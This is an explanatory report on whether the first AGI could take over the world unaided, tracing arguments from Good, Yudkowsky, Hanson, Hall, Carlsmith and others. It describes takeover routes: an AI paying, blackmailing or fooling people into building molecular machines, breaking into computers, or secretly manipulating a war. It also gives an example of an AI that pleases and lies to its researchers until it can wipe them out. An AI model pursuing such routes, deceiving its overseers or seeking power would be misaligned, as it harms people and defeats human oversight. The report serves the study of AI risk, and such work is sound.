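# Would the first artificial general intelligence take over the world unaided? The argument and what AI researchers think of it

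## What the claim says and what it would take for it to be true

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain the power over the world that people and their institutions now hold. One of the many routes writers have imagined, which goes back to an argument the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965, needs only a single machine. In this scenario, a research project builds the first machine that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as a capable person. Designing AI is intellectual work, so the machine can do its designers' job. Without help from human researchers, it builds a better version of itself, which does the same, and within days or months the result is far more capable than any person or rival machine. It then takes control of the world without human allies, and nobody can stop it.

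The story starts with an *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a capable person. It then becomes a *superintelligence*, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A *fast takeoff* lasts from minutes to months, too short for the rest of the world to respond, while a *gradual takeoff* takes years and involves many organisations. (Some writers say "hard" for fast, and "soft" or "slow" for gradual.) A textbook from the French AI-safety centre CeSIA describes fast takeoff as growth whose rate keeps rising, in which capability doubles every month, then every week, then every day.

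*AI R&D* is the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. It requires skilled work and *compute*, meaning computing hardware or the number of operations it performs to train, test and run AI systems. *Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same, with little or no human work. An *intelligence explosion* is a great acceleration in AI progress caused by recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion, since machines could in principle keep improving their successors slowly for decades.

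Whether the loop accelerates depends largely on the *returns to research effort*, r, which is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose machines do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling software efficiency doubles the research those chips can do. If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 70% as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is one half, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so progress slows even though the research is fully automated.

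The remaining term, *decisive strategic advantage*, means a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else if it chooses. Katja Grace (2014), summarizing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book in *Superintelligence 7*, gives his version as advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". The holder may not use such an advantage, because of caution or moral scruples, or may try to use it and fail.

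### Six steps that can fail separately

The takeover story depends on six claims being true, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest.

1. One project reaches AGI clearly first. If three companies get there within the same few weeks, no single machine has a head start. The system must also act as a unit. Grace points out that an AI could outdo all of humanity in total and still hold no strategic advantage, because different parties control different copies of it. A company that sells access to its model creates exactly that situation.

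2. The system can carry on AI R&D without its human team. This means all of the work, including the choice of problems, the experiments and the recognition of a wrong result. Any part that still needs people soon sets the pace. If humans must do a tenth of the work at their old speed, one stage after another, then the whole can go at most ten times faster, even if machines do the other nine tenths instantly.

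3. Its research makes it much more capable, quickly. The returns may be too low for that. Or the gains may be real but narrow, so that the system becomes a brilliant designer of software and remains a mediocre strategist.

4. Rivals cannot catch up or interfere in time. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the view that even a small lead suffices: once machines do the research, only their own ability limits the pace, and whoever crosses that threshold first pulls away for good. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives two reasons for doubt. Catching up with the frontier may be easier than pushing it forward, and a competitor who steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) gets the lead without doing the research. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* puts the same disagreement in economic terms, as a question of whether early advantages erode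 or entrench themselves. Interference is a separate danger for the leader, since a government that could never build the system might still cut off its electricity.

5. The system can turn capability into control of the physical world and of institutions. It has to end up commanding things like armies, power stations and payment systems. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) denies that there is any fixed level of ability at which a system becomes dominant, because dominance depends on the gap between it and its rivals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on when AI systems would seek power, adds that the first superintelligence would not arrive in today's world. Somewhat weaker AI systems would already exist, some of them inside the same company, and their makers would probably have set many of them to work on computer security and on watching for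 such an attempt.

6. It wants to.

Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, given that the earlier steps hold, arrives at roughly a 25% chance that they all hold. But the steps depend on one another, and the result is only as reliable as the conditional estimates behind it. A very quick gain in capability leaves rivals little time to react and probably makes institutions easier to overpower, so a person convinced of the quick gain will also rate the later steps as more likely.

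The other five steps concern what a system can do and what others can do about it. The motive depends on the goals the system acquired in training, which a list of its abilities does not reveal. Saying that a system "wants" something need not imply that it has feelings. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith counts an AI as trying to take over if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help it take over. For that to happen, the system must make plans and stick to them. It must care about some outcome in the world, over a period long enough for power to be useful. It must also judge its best takeover plan to be better than its best peaceful plan.

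How strong a motive the system needs depends on how easy takeover would be. If takeover is nearly effortless, a slight preference for having power may be enough, because the system has little reason to worry about failure and so many routes to choose from that it can probably find one that breaks none of its own prohibitions. If takeover is risky, the system needs a strong reason to prefer it to continuing its ordinary work. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments rely heavily on the assumption that takeover would be nearly effortless.

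AI alignment is the field that studies how to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. Whether the first AGI could take over unaided can be examined without solving that problem, by assuming that the AGI would want to. The rest of this report makes that assumption. It is a large one, so concluding that the AGI could take over would not be a forecast that it will.

### Two meanings of "unaided"

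The idea of a machine doing all this by itself conflates two feats. *Unaided research* is AI R&D that machines do without human researchers. *Unaided seizure* is taking power without willing human allies and without people having already handed over control.

"Unaided" can describe the AI research or the seizure of power, and either could be unaided without the other. If a company's machines designed, trained and tested every new model after the research staff had left for good, the research would be unaided. But the machines would not have seized power if the company still owned the building, paid for the electricity and decided who could use the models. If a model that thousands of engineers had built over many years, and that had never improved itself, broke into military and banking networks and forced governments to obey it without an accomplice, the seizure would be unaided even though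 people had done all the research. A laboratory that runs without researchers is therefore evidence about the research half of the claim, but little evidence about whether its machines could take and keep control of a city.

It is not always clear whether an AGI has seized power unaided. A general who knowingly takes a machine's advice to win a civil war is a willing ally, but a courier who doesn't know that a machine runs the front company he works for is not. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting under Grace's summary, suggested that a takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with an AGI secretly manipulating events or advising one side. In both cases the AGI is in charge when the war ends. The seizure may still count as unaided if the AGI only manipulates events, but if it is a faction's trusted adviser, it has allies.

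Whether an AI takes over unaided also depends on what counts as a single AI. Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* defines a "unilateral" decisive strategic advantage as one where a single AI agent could take over without the cooperation of other AI agents. He is inclined to treat every running copy of a model as a separate AI, and notes that copies need not share goals. In the story of the first AGI, thousands of copies count as one system so long as they work towards the same end, which is an assumption about their goals.

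### A six-month lead at two speeds

Whether rivals can catch up depends on both how far ahead the leader is and how fast all the projects are improving. Suppose two projects follow the same path of improvement, with one six months behind the other. The leader is then 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower, where L is the lead (here six months) and D is the time capability takes to double.

A six-month lead is a larger advantage when capability grows faster. If capability doubles every year, six months is half a doubling, and the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(6/12), or about 1.4. If capability doubles every month, six months is six doublings, and the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^6, or 64.

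In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) used this effect to argue that even a gradual takeoff might leave one project able to dominate the rest. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, he reasoned, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. He later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had mistakenly treated a lead in ideas as if it were a lead in time. He illustrates this with two identical cars that speed up one after the other as they join a motorway. The car that set off three seconds earlier stays three seconds ahead, while the distance between them grows. But if most of the push comes from a strong wind behind both cars, the lead in seconds shrinks.

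The same thing can happen to the six-month lead. Suppose capability doubles every year, so the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If a published discovery then lets both projects double every month from the same day, the leader is still 1.4 times as capable, but the follower is only about two weeks behind, because half a doubling now takes half a month. To get the factor of 64, the leader must keep the cause of its speed-up secret, and the follower must take another six months to find it.

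Even a factor of 64 may not be much. In a guest passage in Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That would take a little over 13 months if productivity doubled every month, or about three months if it doubled every week. Outcompeting the whole world is harder than beating one rival, and perhaps harder than necessary. A commenter on the same post objected that a project might only have to defeat the world's armies, which are a small part of the world economy.

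### Who ends up with the power

Discussions of AI takeover often mix three outcomes. In one, an AI system seizes power for its own ends, against the wishes of everyone, including the people who built it. This is the outcome described in the claim about the first AGI.

In another case, a company, a state or a handful of people use AI to seize power. The AI may be just as capable and the domination just as complete, but the AI is following orders. The motive is then human, and the AI has human allies by definition, because people are in command.

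Power can also pass to many AI systems gradually, without a seizure. In the scenario Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment*, firms hand decisions to AI systems because the systems decide faster and better, and firms that hold back lose to competitors. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, so people have less influence as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. None of this requires a first AGI with a lead, a fast takeoff, or an AI that seeks power, yet people could permanently lose the ability to influence what happens to them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, also distinguishes them from the conventional accounts in which AI systems rapidly seize control.

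It could be hard to tell whether an AI had taken over. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo imagines AI systems taking over the corporation that built or bought them, which then takes over the United States government through lobbying, activism and some skulduggery. To an outsider, this would look like a coup by the company. Some AI takeovers also wouldn't fit the claim that the first AGI would take over unaided. If people had already let AI systems run most of the economy and the army, and those systems then refused to give back control, AI would have taken over, but people would have given it much of its power beforehand.

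## 1965 to 2008: The argument that one self-improving machine could outrun the world

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is mostly about the brain, but one paragraph contains the argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People who quote Good often leave out that condition.

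Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, meant this mainly as a hope. He thought human survival depended on building the machine early. According to the extracts in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he guessed that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

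Good's argument has two stated premises. The first is that people will build a machine that beats everyone at every kind of intellectual work, and the second is that designing machines is intellectual work. Together they imply that the machine will be a better designer than any person, but not that it can design something better than itself or that its successors can keep doing so. People would by then have designed something cleverer than themselves, which is some reason to think a cleverer designer could do the same, but Good needed three more assumptions to conclude that there would be an intelligence explosion.

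Designing machines involves many jobs, but Good treated it as one skill that a single mind can have more or less of. No one person designs a computer, and a machine that beats any single engineer might still be slower than a thousand of them working together, unless its owners can afford to run a thousand copies. Some of the work is experiment, and even a clever experimenter has to wait for the result. Good's machine also starts well ahead of an AGI, which might be unable to match the best of the human designers who built it.

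He also assumed that the improvements would not shrink from one machine to the next. Suppose the first machine is 10% better than its designers, the second is 5% better than the first, the third is 2.5% better than the second, and so on. Every machine designs a better machine, as Good said it would, but none is ever more than 22% better than the original designers.

Finally, Good assumed that the machine has the hardware it needs. He expected computers to send pulses perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but still thought that an ultraintelligent machine would have to carry out a huge number of operations at once. A better design for such a machine has to be manufactured before it can run. If every generation needs new chips, the machine can improve itself only as fast as factories run by people can make them.

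Later writers, not Good, added the claims that only one project would have an ultraintelligent machine, that the explosion would take days rather than decades, and that the machine would seize power.

### A program that rewrites itself

In his early writing, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described how a machine might improve itself without a factory. His "seed AI" is a program built to understand and rewrite its own code. It has to start out good enough at AI programming to make itself better at it, even if it doesn't match people at everything. It can keep improving without new chips as long as the gains come from software.

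Yudkowsky applied this idea to the risk of disaster in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He compared a self-improving program with the two processes that had produced complex designs until then. Natural selection improves animals, but apart from a few innovations such as sex, it works much as it always has. People accumulate knowledge, but with brains that have hardly changed in 10,000 years. A program that rewrites its own code improves its own ability to make improvements, and Yudkowsky thought its intelligence might leap once it crossed some threshold.

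Yudkowsky gave other reasons to expect a leap. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, with about six times as much prefrontal cortex, and humans can do far more. People may also misjudge how close a machine is to them, because they put a stupid person and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, the two are almost next to each other. A machine could seem dumb for years and then pass both in a short time, although Yudkowsky did not find that exact scenario plausible because he didn't expect a machine to improve slowly and steadily.

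Yudkowsky thought it "extremely questionable" that AI mainly lacked large computers. He thought it lacked understanding, and that better hardware reduced how much understanding a builder needed. Nuclear weapons require large, visible plants to enrich uranium, but computer chips, the raw material for AI, were already in wristwatches and dishwashers. If he was right, nobody could stop a dangerous AI project by looking for large facilities.

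### The nuclear pile at 0.9994 and 1.0006

Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to answer people who doubted the leap because AI research had always been slow. In 1942, physicists under Enrico Fermi stacked layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court in Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of those neutrons split other atoms. Physicists use k for the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. A chain of fissions grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

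Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December, with 57 layers in place, his team drew out the last control rod a little at a time. The radiation rose and levelled off after each early pull, but after the final pull it kept climbing because k had reached 1.0006. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing by a factor of about 16,000.

Yudkowsky supposed that each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to k further improvements. If the AI starts with 1,000 improvements, the 12,000th round contains less than one when k is 0.9994 and more than 1.3 million when k is 1.0006. The physicists had added material slowly and steadily, so programmers working the same way might also raise k above 1 and produce a sudden leap.

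He also argued that the pace at which people do AI research is no guide to the pace of an AI once it exists. The physicists needed years to build the pile, but once it was running, it went at the speed of nuclear reactions. It could have gone far faster than it did. For every 100 fissions, about 242 neutrons emerge almost instantly and about 1.6 emerge some ten seconds later, and these few late neutrons stretch the average generation to roughly a tenth of a second. At k = 1.0006 a doubling takes a little under 1,200 generations, which is why the radiation took two minutes to double. Had k been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, a state physicists call "prompt critical", the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second.

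The comparison explains how a smooth build-up could end in a leap, but it is not a reason to believe that k for an AI would be above 1. Yudkowsky wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that he was not arguing by analogy. The speed of growth depends as much on the length of a round as on k. If each round lasted a month, a realistic time for training a large AI model today, k = 1.0006 would mean one doubling every 96 years. Doubling every month would require k = 2.

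Neutrons are also all alike, whereas each improvement to a program must be new. k falls as the easy improvements run out and rises as the program gets better at finding new ones. With k and the length of a round fixed, the number of neutrons in a reactor doubles at a steady rate, like automated research with returns (r) of exactly 1. An accelerating takeoff requires k to grow or the rounds to get shorter.

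### A takeover with a human in the middle

Yudkowsky then imagined how a very fast mind might gain control of the physical world. A machine that thinks a million times faster than a person does a year of thinking every 31 seconds. In his story, it solves a hard problem in biochemistry, orders materials from commercial laboratories by email, and finds someone to mix them. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones. About a week after solving the problem, the AI can manufacture things on a large scale without human labor, and people are too slow to affect what happens next.

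The person who does the mixing has been "paid, blackmailed, or fooled". The laboratories and couriers also help, without knowing who their customer is. The takeover still counts as unaided if that person believes a cover story, but not if he takes the money knowing what the work is for. Either way, the machine depends during the decisive week on people who could refuse, make a mistake or call the police.

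Yudkowsky offered the story as one imaginable route and warned that every added detail makes a story less likely to be true. Part of it has since happened, but through a specialised tool that a team of people built. In 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could.

### Hanson's growth eras

The economist Robin Hanson shared a blog with Yudkowsky, and in late 2008 the two argued there about a sudden takeoff, which they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Both thought that machine intelligence would be among the most important developments in history and would more likely than not arrive within a century. They disagreed about whether a single program, written by hand, would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson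 put the chance below 1% and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

Hanson was not predicting slow change. His article *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum that June, divided human history into eras of steady growth separated by abrupt transitions. For the hunting era, he used population as a proxy for the size of the economy.

| Era | Time to double | Speed-up over the era before |
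|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |
| Next era, if the pattern holds | a week to a month | 60 to 250 times |

The last row is Hanson's own forecast. It is faster than his pattern implies, since dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives about three months and three weeks respectively. The three eras had similar numbers of doublings (nine, seven and ten), which suggested to him that the next transition might be due. During the debate he gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

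He reasoned that only something that affected nearly all work could cause such a jump, because improvements to one small sector run into diminishing returns. Machines able to do most human jobs would qualify. His best guess was brain emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars and the millionth only thousands, so skilled labour would stop being scarce.

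Most people would call a world economy that doubled every month a fast takeoff. Hanson still rejected the takeover scenario, because he expected the growth to come from millions of machines with many owners. He thought it unlikely that a single machine would soon go through a series of innovations unnoticed within a week and then take over the world.

Yudkowsky objected that a trend lasts only as long as its causes. Computer chips had improved steadily under human engineers whose brains all ran at the same speed. If engineers thought a million times faster, he argued, progress would surely speed up, though he didn't claim to know by how much. Farming, tractors and better chips were new designs from the same human brain, while an AI that rewrote itself would change the designer. He therefore thought that past growth rates could not be used to predict what would happen once such an AI existed.

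Hanson turned this into a test. If changes to the designer matter most, the biggest accelerations in history should coincide with changes in how people think, such as writing and science. He argued that they don't. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote hardly helped farmers. Yudkowsky answered that he was interested in how fast new designs accumulate, and that population and output are poor measures of this. Farming mattered to him because it led to cities, specialists and debt records, and so to writing. Hanson replied that he couldn't see how anyone could be confident in ideas that did not connect to the historical record. Hanson had the stronger position on the evidence, because past economic growth can't support a theory that makes no prediction about it, though the theory may still be true.

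### Many small insights or one big one

Hanson's main example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have seen so clearly where a technology was going. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. In the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team broke up.

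Hanson doubted that a visit to the future would have helped. A useful tool depends on a few key ideas and thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. If intelligence is like that, a clever architecture is not enough to produce it. A program that discovered a better architecture and could rewrite its own code would still lack most of what it needs, including the knowledge to rewrite that code well.

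Yudkowsky found the comparison between a computer mouse and a self-improving AI bewildering. His own example was the human brain. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genes (his figure) and separated only a few million years ago, but only humans build cities. He suggested that one improvement had led to another. Modelling other minds might have led to modelling one's own, then to language, then to politics, which rewarded further cleverness. In his account, human abilities leapt ahead even though selection pressure had stayed about the same.

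He made fun of the opposing view in a dialogue set before civilisation, in which a sceptic insists that humans will trade ideas with chimpanzees and that neither species will achieve much. The joke works because the sceptic's points are reasonable, since brains had existed for hundreds of millions of years without producing machines, and a human had no obvious way to make anything as intricate as a cell.

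He also believed that some abstract insights solve many problems at once. A person who has Newton's calculus, for example, can do things that any number of people without it cannot. If there were a similar insight about intelligence, a small team that found it could overtake thousands of researchers making small improvements, and so could a machine that found it for itself.

The chimpanzee comparison is good evidence that a modest change in a brain can make a vast difference to what a species does. It is weaker evidence about a lone AI. Humans took at least hundreds of thousands of years to surpass chimpanzees, and no individual did it alone. People talked to one another and built up knowledge over many generations. They also didn't redesign their own brains, which is the step that seed AI depends on.

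### Trade and copying

Even if a machine makes a great discovery, others may get hold of it. Hanson listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor in a race pulls ahead. The lead is larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when past wins help the winner to win again. It is smaller when information leaks, when competitors use common standards, and when they need supplies from one another, because then a winner's suppliers gain too. The earliest form of life seems to have wiped out every alternative. The first farmers and the first industrialists got much less of an advantage, and Hanson thought this was because people could copy them.

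He added that chimpanzees did not share in human progress because a genetic improvement to the human brain could not pass to another species and spread only as humans spread. But ideas spread between people by imitation. He asked what would stop discoveries from spreading between AI systems in the same way, and why a hostile AI with valuable discoveries would start a war when it could sell them. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall also argued that a machine would do better by trading.

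Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that AI systems would share improvements through a market, but he said such a market would not help people much. Humans can't install a better cortex or faster neurons, so they would fall behind all the machines. This is a serious reply if the worry is that humans will lose control, but it gives little support to the claim that the *first* AGI will take over, because in that market the first AGI would be one trader among many.

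Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts, argued for a single winner in terms closer to Hanson's own. If one project were the first to make brain emulations that cost less than the engineers they replace, it could set thousands of them to work on making emulations cheaper. If it sold the technology, competitors would copy it and the profits would vanish, so the project would have a commercial reason to keep it secret and go on improving it. Hanson replied that wealth from one product gives no special advantage in finding the next. The economist James Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever money it needed. Shulman answered that money would not be enough, because until the rival worked out the design itself, it would have to spend its research budget on human researchers, who would be slower and more expensive than emulations.

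The size of the lead therefore depended on how long the project could keep its design secret. Shulman also expected governments to take an interest in such a project and thought they might well nationalise it, which would leave people in command.

Shulman also doubted that trade would keep the peace. In Hanson's world of cheap emulations, most would earn barely enough to pay for their own hardware, and whole groups would face deletion whenever a better worker came along. Shulman saw no reason for them to accept this, and noted that numbers, ability and access to weapons often count for more than legal ownership. If he was right, machines could take power from people even if no single machine got far ahead of the rest.

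### Returns on thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky restated the argument as a question about investment, asking how much more thinking an AI can do for each unit of thinking it puts into better algorithms or into more and faster computers. Good had left out a premise here, which the philosopher David Chalmers had already named the "proportionality thesis": a given increase in intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design. Yudkowsky asked whether anything like it holds and described three worlds, again using k as a rough label.

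If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Many problems in computer science require ten times the computing for each fixed step of progress. Suppose an AI with a million units of thought gains only the logarithm of that number, which is 6. If it adds those 6 units and tries again, it gains about 6.000003. Reinvestment achieves almost nothing, and millions of artificial geniuses accomplish little more than one would.

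If k is slightly above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion", in which AI systems join the economy, growth gradually speeds up, and no single system contributes more than a tiny part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

In the "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1 and the AI can reinvest quickly. It rewrites its software, or buys or steals time on existing computers, without waiting for new chip factories. In the same way, the prompt-critical pile grows without waiting for the late neutrons.

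His main evidence for high returns again came from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains apparently didn't become drastically harder to improve as they got better. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It is also at most indirect evidence about whether a brain can find improvements to itself, because it concerns how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains.

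The paper was more cautious than the 2008 chapter. It presented the size of the returns as an open problem and called for curves that historical data could rule out, which economists later attempted with formal growth models. Even high returns would not settle who benefits from them. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* argues that a single winner follows only if self-improvement is the fastest route to better AI. If buying ideas, hiring people or copying rivals is faster, the leader has no source of growth that its rivals lack.

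Hanson had not changed his mind by July 2014, when he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and wrote a blog post titled "I Still Don't Get Foom". He took intelligence to mean average ability across many mental tasks. He could accept that machines would eventually do almost all of these tasks better than people, and that growth would become faster and more uneven, but not that one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources would go within weeks from losing to a single human to beating everyone. If intelligence is such an average, a machine that finds one better method improves at some tasks but still has to catch up on the others.

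### How the premises have held up

Hanson's best guess was emulation, and Yudkowsky pictured programmers writing a mind that could read its own code. The AI systems that arrived were instead large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text. Their knowledge is spread over billions of numerical weights that nobody wrote or can edit line by line.

Yudkowsky's premise about hardware has held up worst. The leading models depend on data centres that cost billions of dollars and use as much electricity as a city, the kind of large, visible installations he thought AI would not need. Training a new large model takes weeks or months, so a system can't rewrite itself overnight. Some fast improvement is still possible, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips and a running system can improve the software around it without retraining. He was right, however, that growing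 computing power would let people build AI they did not understand.

The evidence is less clear on whether AI needs one architecture or many pieces. A single fairly simple design, the transformer, now handles prose, computer code and images without thousands of separately built modules, which favours Yudkowsky. But a transformer can do nothing useful until it has been trained on the writing of millions of people, which is close to Hanson's picture of knowledge accumulating in a large community. AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind announced in 2017, is better evidence for Yudkowsky. It learned the board game Go without studying any human games, and after three days it could beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. However, Go has fixed rules and a program can easily play millions of games against itself, conditions that few problems in science or politics share.

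Hanson's premise about copying has held up so far. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, OpenAI built its GPT models on it, and competitors soon had comparable systems. AI companies also sell access to their models, much as he expected the owners of useful machines to do. But this spread of ideas and access depends on people who publish, change jobs and want revenue. It would protect the rest of the world much less if one company's machines did most of its research and the company kept the machines and their discoveries to itself.

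The argument depends most on the premise that returns stay high once machines do the research. Researchers could not test this during the first decade of large neural networks, because humans still did most of the work. Progress in those years was fast but fairly steady, which fits Hanson's view. It doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's, since the radiation in Fermi's pile also rose in small steps until the last pull on the control rod.

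## 2007 to 2013: What researchers trying to build AGI answered

Around 2010, most AI researchers worked on particular tasks, such as recognising speech or ranking search results. A small minority were trying to build AGI, and in 2008 they began holding their own annual conference. A workshop at the 2009 meeting scheduled a panel on the possibility of a hard takeoff, according to the AGI Conference's *Conference Schedule*.

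Some of these researchers accepted Good's argument more or less as he wrote it. Steve Omohundro quoted it in his *Foresight Vision Talk Self Improving AI and Designing 2030* (2007) as a sign of the runaway that self-improving AI makes possible. Others agreed that machines would eventually improve themselves but doubted that the first AGI would do it alone. The researchers disagreed about whether the people who built the first AGI, the AGI itself, or both would do the work of getting from there to a superintelligence.

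### Hall's community of machine scientists

AI researchers called the belief that a program could go on improving itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy", because every attempt had stalled. Hall (2007) recounts in *Self-improving AI* that the programs that came closest, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, seemed to work well for a while and then stopped making progress. Animals are limited in the same way. Chimpanzees can learn, but they will never build even a chimp-level AI.

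Hall still concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible, because science already does it. A single scientist forgets things, grows old and gets stuck in a way of thinking, but the scientific community outlives its members, and when most of them are wrong, somebody like Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift, can eventually change their minds. Hall suspected that an average human mind falls just short of what unlimited self-improvement requires, so a machine equal to an average person might get a lot of work done but never achieve it.

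Hall thought takeoff would require a whole community of machines as able as research scientists, so it would come more slowly than people feared. He expected people to do the research until machines became good enough at it, and a society of machines to do it after that. He also had practical reasons for calm. He estimated that one human-level AI would take up one of the ten or so largest supercomputers in the world. He expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, because automatic programming was among the least developed parts of the field.

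In *Singularity, part 3*, a Foresight Institute blog post, Hall called many stories of an overnight takeoff "circular" because they seem to give the machine superhuman abilities before it has improved itself. Improving a program usually means deciding what a better one would do, and Hall thought this took the full range of human abilities. So he didn't expect a machine to be vastly better at programming than at everything else.

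His forecast about jobs was wrong. Language models became useful for programming while still making elementary mistakes at other work, and driving a truck turned out to be harder to automate than writing code. His point about circularity holds up better. A machine that can write any program its users describe may still be poor at choosing which experiment to run next, and AI R&D requires both skills.

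### Why a lone machine would go shopping

Hall's economic argument comes from "Engineering Utopia", a paper for the *AGI-08 Workshop on the Sociocultural, Ethical and Futurological Implications* of AGI. A machine that wants to improve itself needs better software, better chips, electricity and physical space. If it tries to produce all of these itself, it competes with every firm in the world at once, and those firms keep improving their products. Hall thought the machine would do better to specialise in what it does best, sell that, and buy the rest.

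Brian Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014) argues that a lone AI would have to outpace an economy of 7 billion people, along with its natural resources and physical capital. He found this one of the more convincing arguments against a sudden takeoff. He adds that power-hungry people usually go into finance, lobbying or technology instead of plotting in a basement, and asks why an AI would be different.

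This is a good argument against a machine that cuts itself off from everyone else, but a weaker one against a machine that buys its chips from the same factories as its rivals and keeps only its software discoveries secret. Such a machine only has to outpace other AI projects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes how quickly AI capabilities improve from how quickly they change the economy. If capabilities improve fast and spread slowly, a laboratory could make great progress while outsiders see little of it.

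Trade might not help people much either, as Yudkowsky had told Hanson. *Human-AGI Integration and Trade*, which cites Hall's paper, suggests that AGIs would buy goods, including computers, from humans only until they could make them themselves.

Tomasik's own reservation is that software can copy itself. An AI trying to spread everywhere could become a product that many people install, which is what Hall recommends. It might then break into computers around the world or trick people into giving it access to important systems. Tomasik thought this more plausible than a rapidly self-improving superintelligence, and noted that even a human-level system might manage it. An AI could take over unaided in this way without having done any research on its own.

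### Goertzel and the takeoff that lasts for years

Ben Goertzel founded the AGI conference series and led OpenCog, an open-source project to build an AGI. The Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, had helped to fund OpenCog, and Goertzel had held the title of director of research there. By 2010, people influenced by the institute were telling him that he might kill everyone if his project succeeded. He answered in an essay on "the Singularity Institute's Scary Idea", which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) republished.

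The Scary Idea, in his wording, is that building advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" will very probably end the human race. He said he could find no clear argument for it, so he assembled one from four premises: most possible minds would not be friendly to humans; human values are fragile, so a near copy of them isn't good enough; a hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level; and a hard takeoff that starts from an AGI without proven safeguards will probably end badly.

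Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely until some system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever human. He expected progress up to that level to be somewhat gradual, so researchers could build artificial toddlers and laboratory assistants, study how they behaved, and know much more when they decided what to do next.

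That plan assumes that early systems show how later ones will behave. A weak AI that would like to seize power has little reason to try, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what it would do once it could succeed. One commenter on a later Goertzel post made this objection with an imaginary AI that wants to maximise the number of smiling faces. It pleases its researchers while it is weak, lies to them when it is about as clever as they are, and wipes them out once it is far cleverer.

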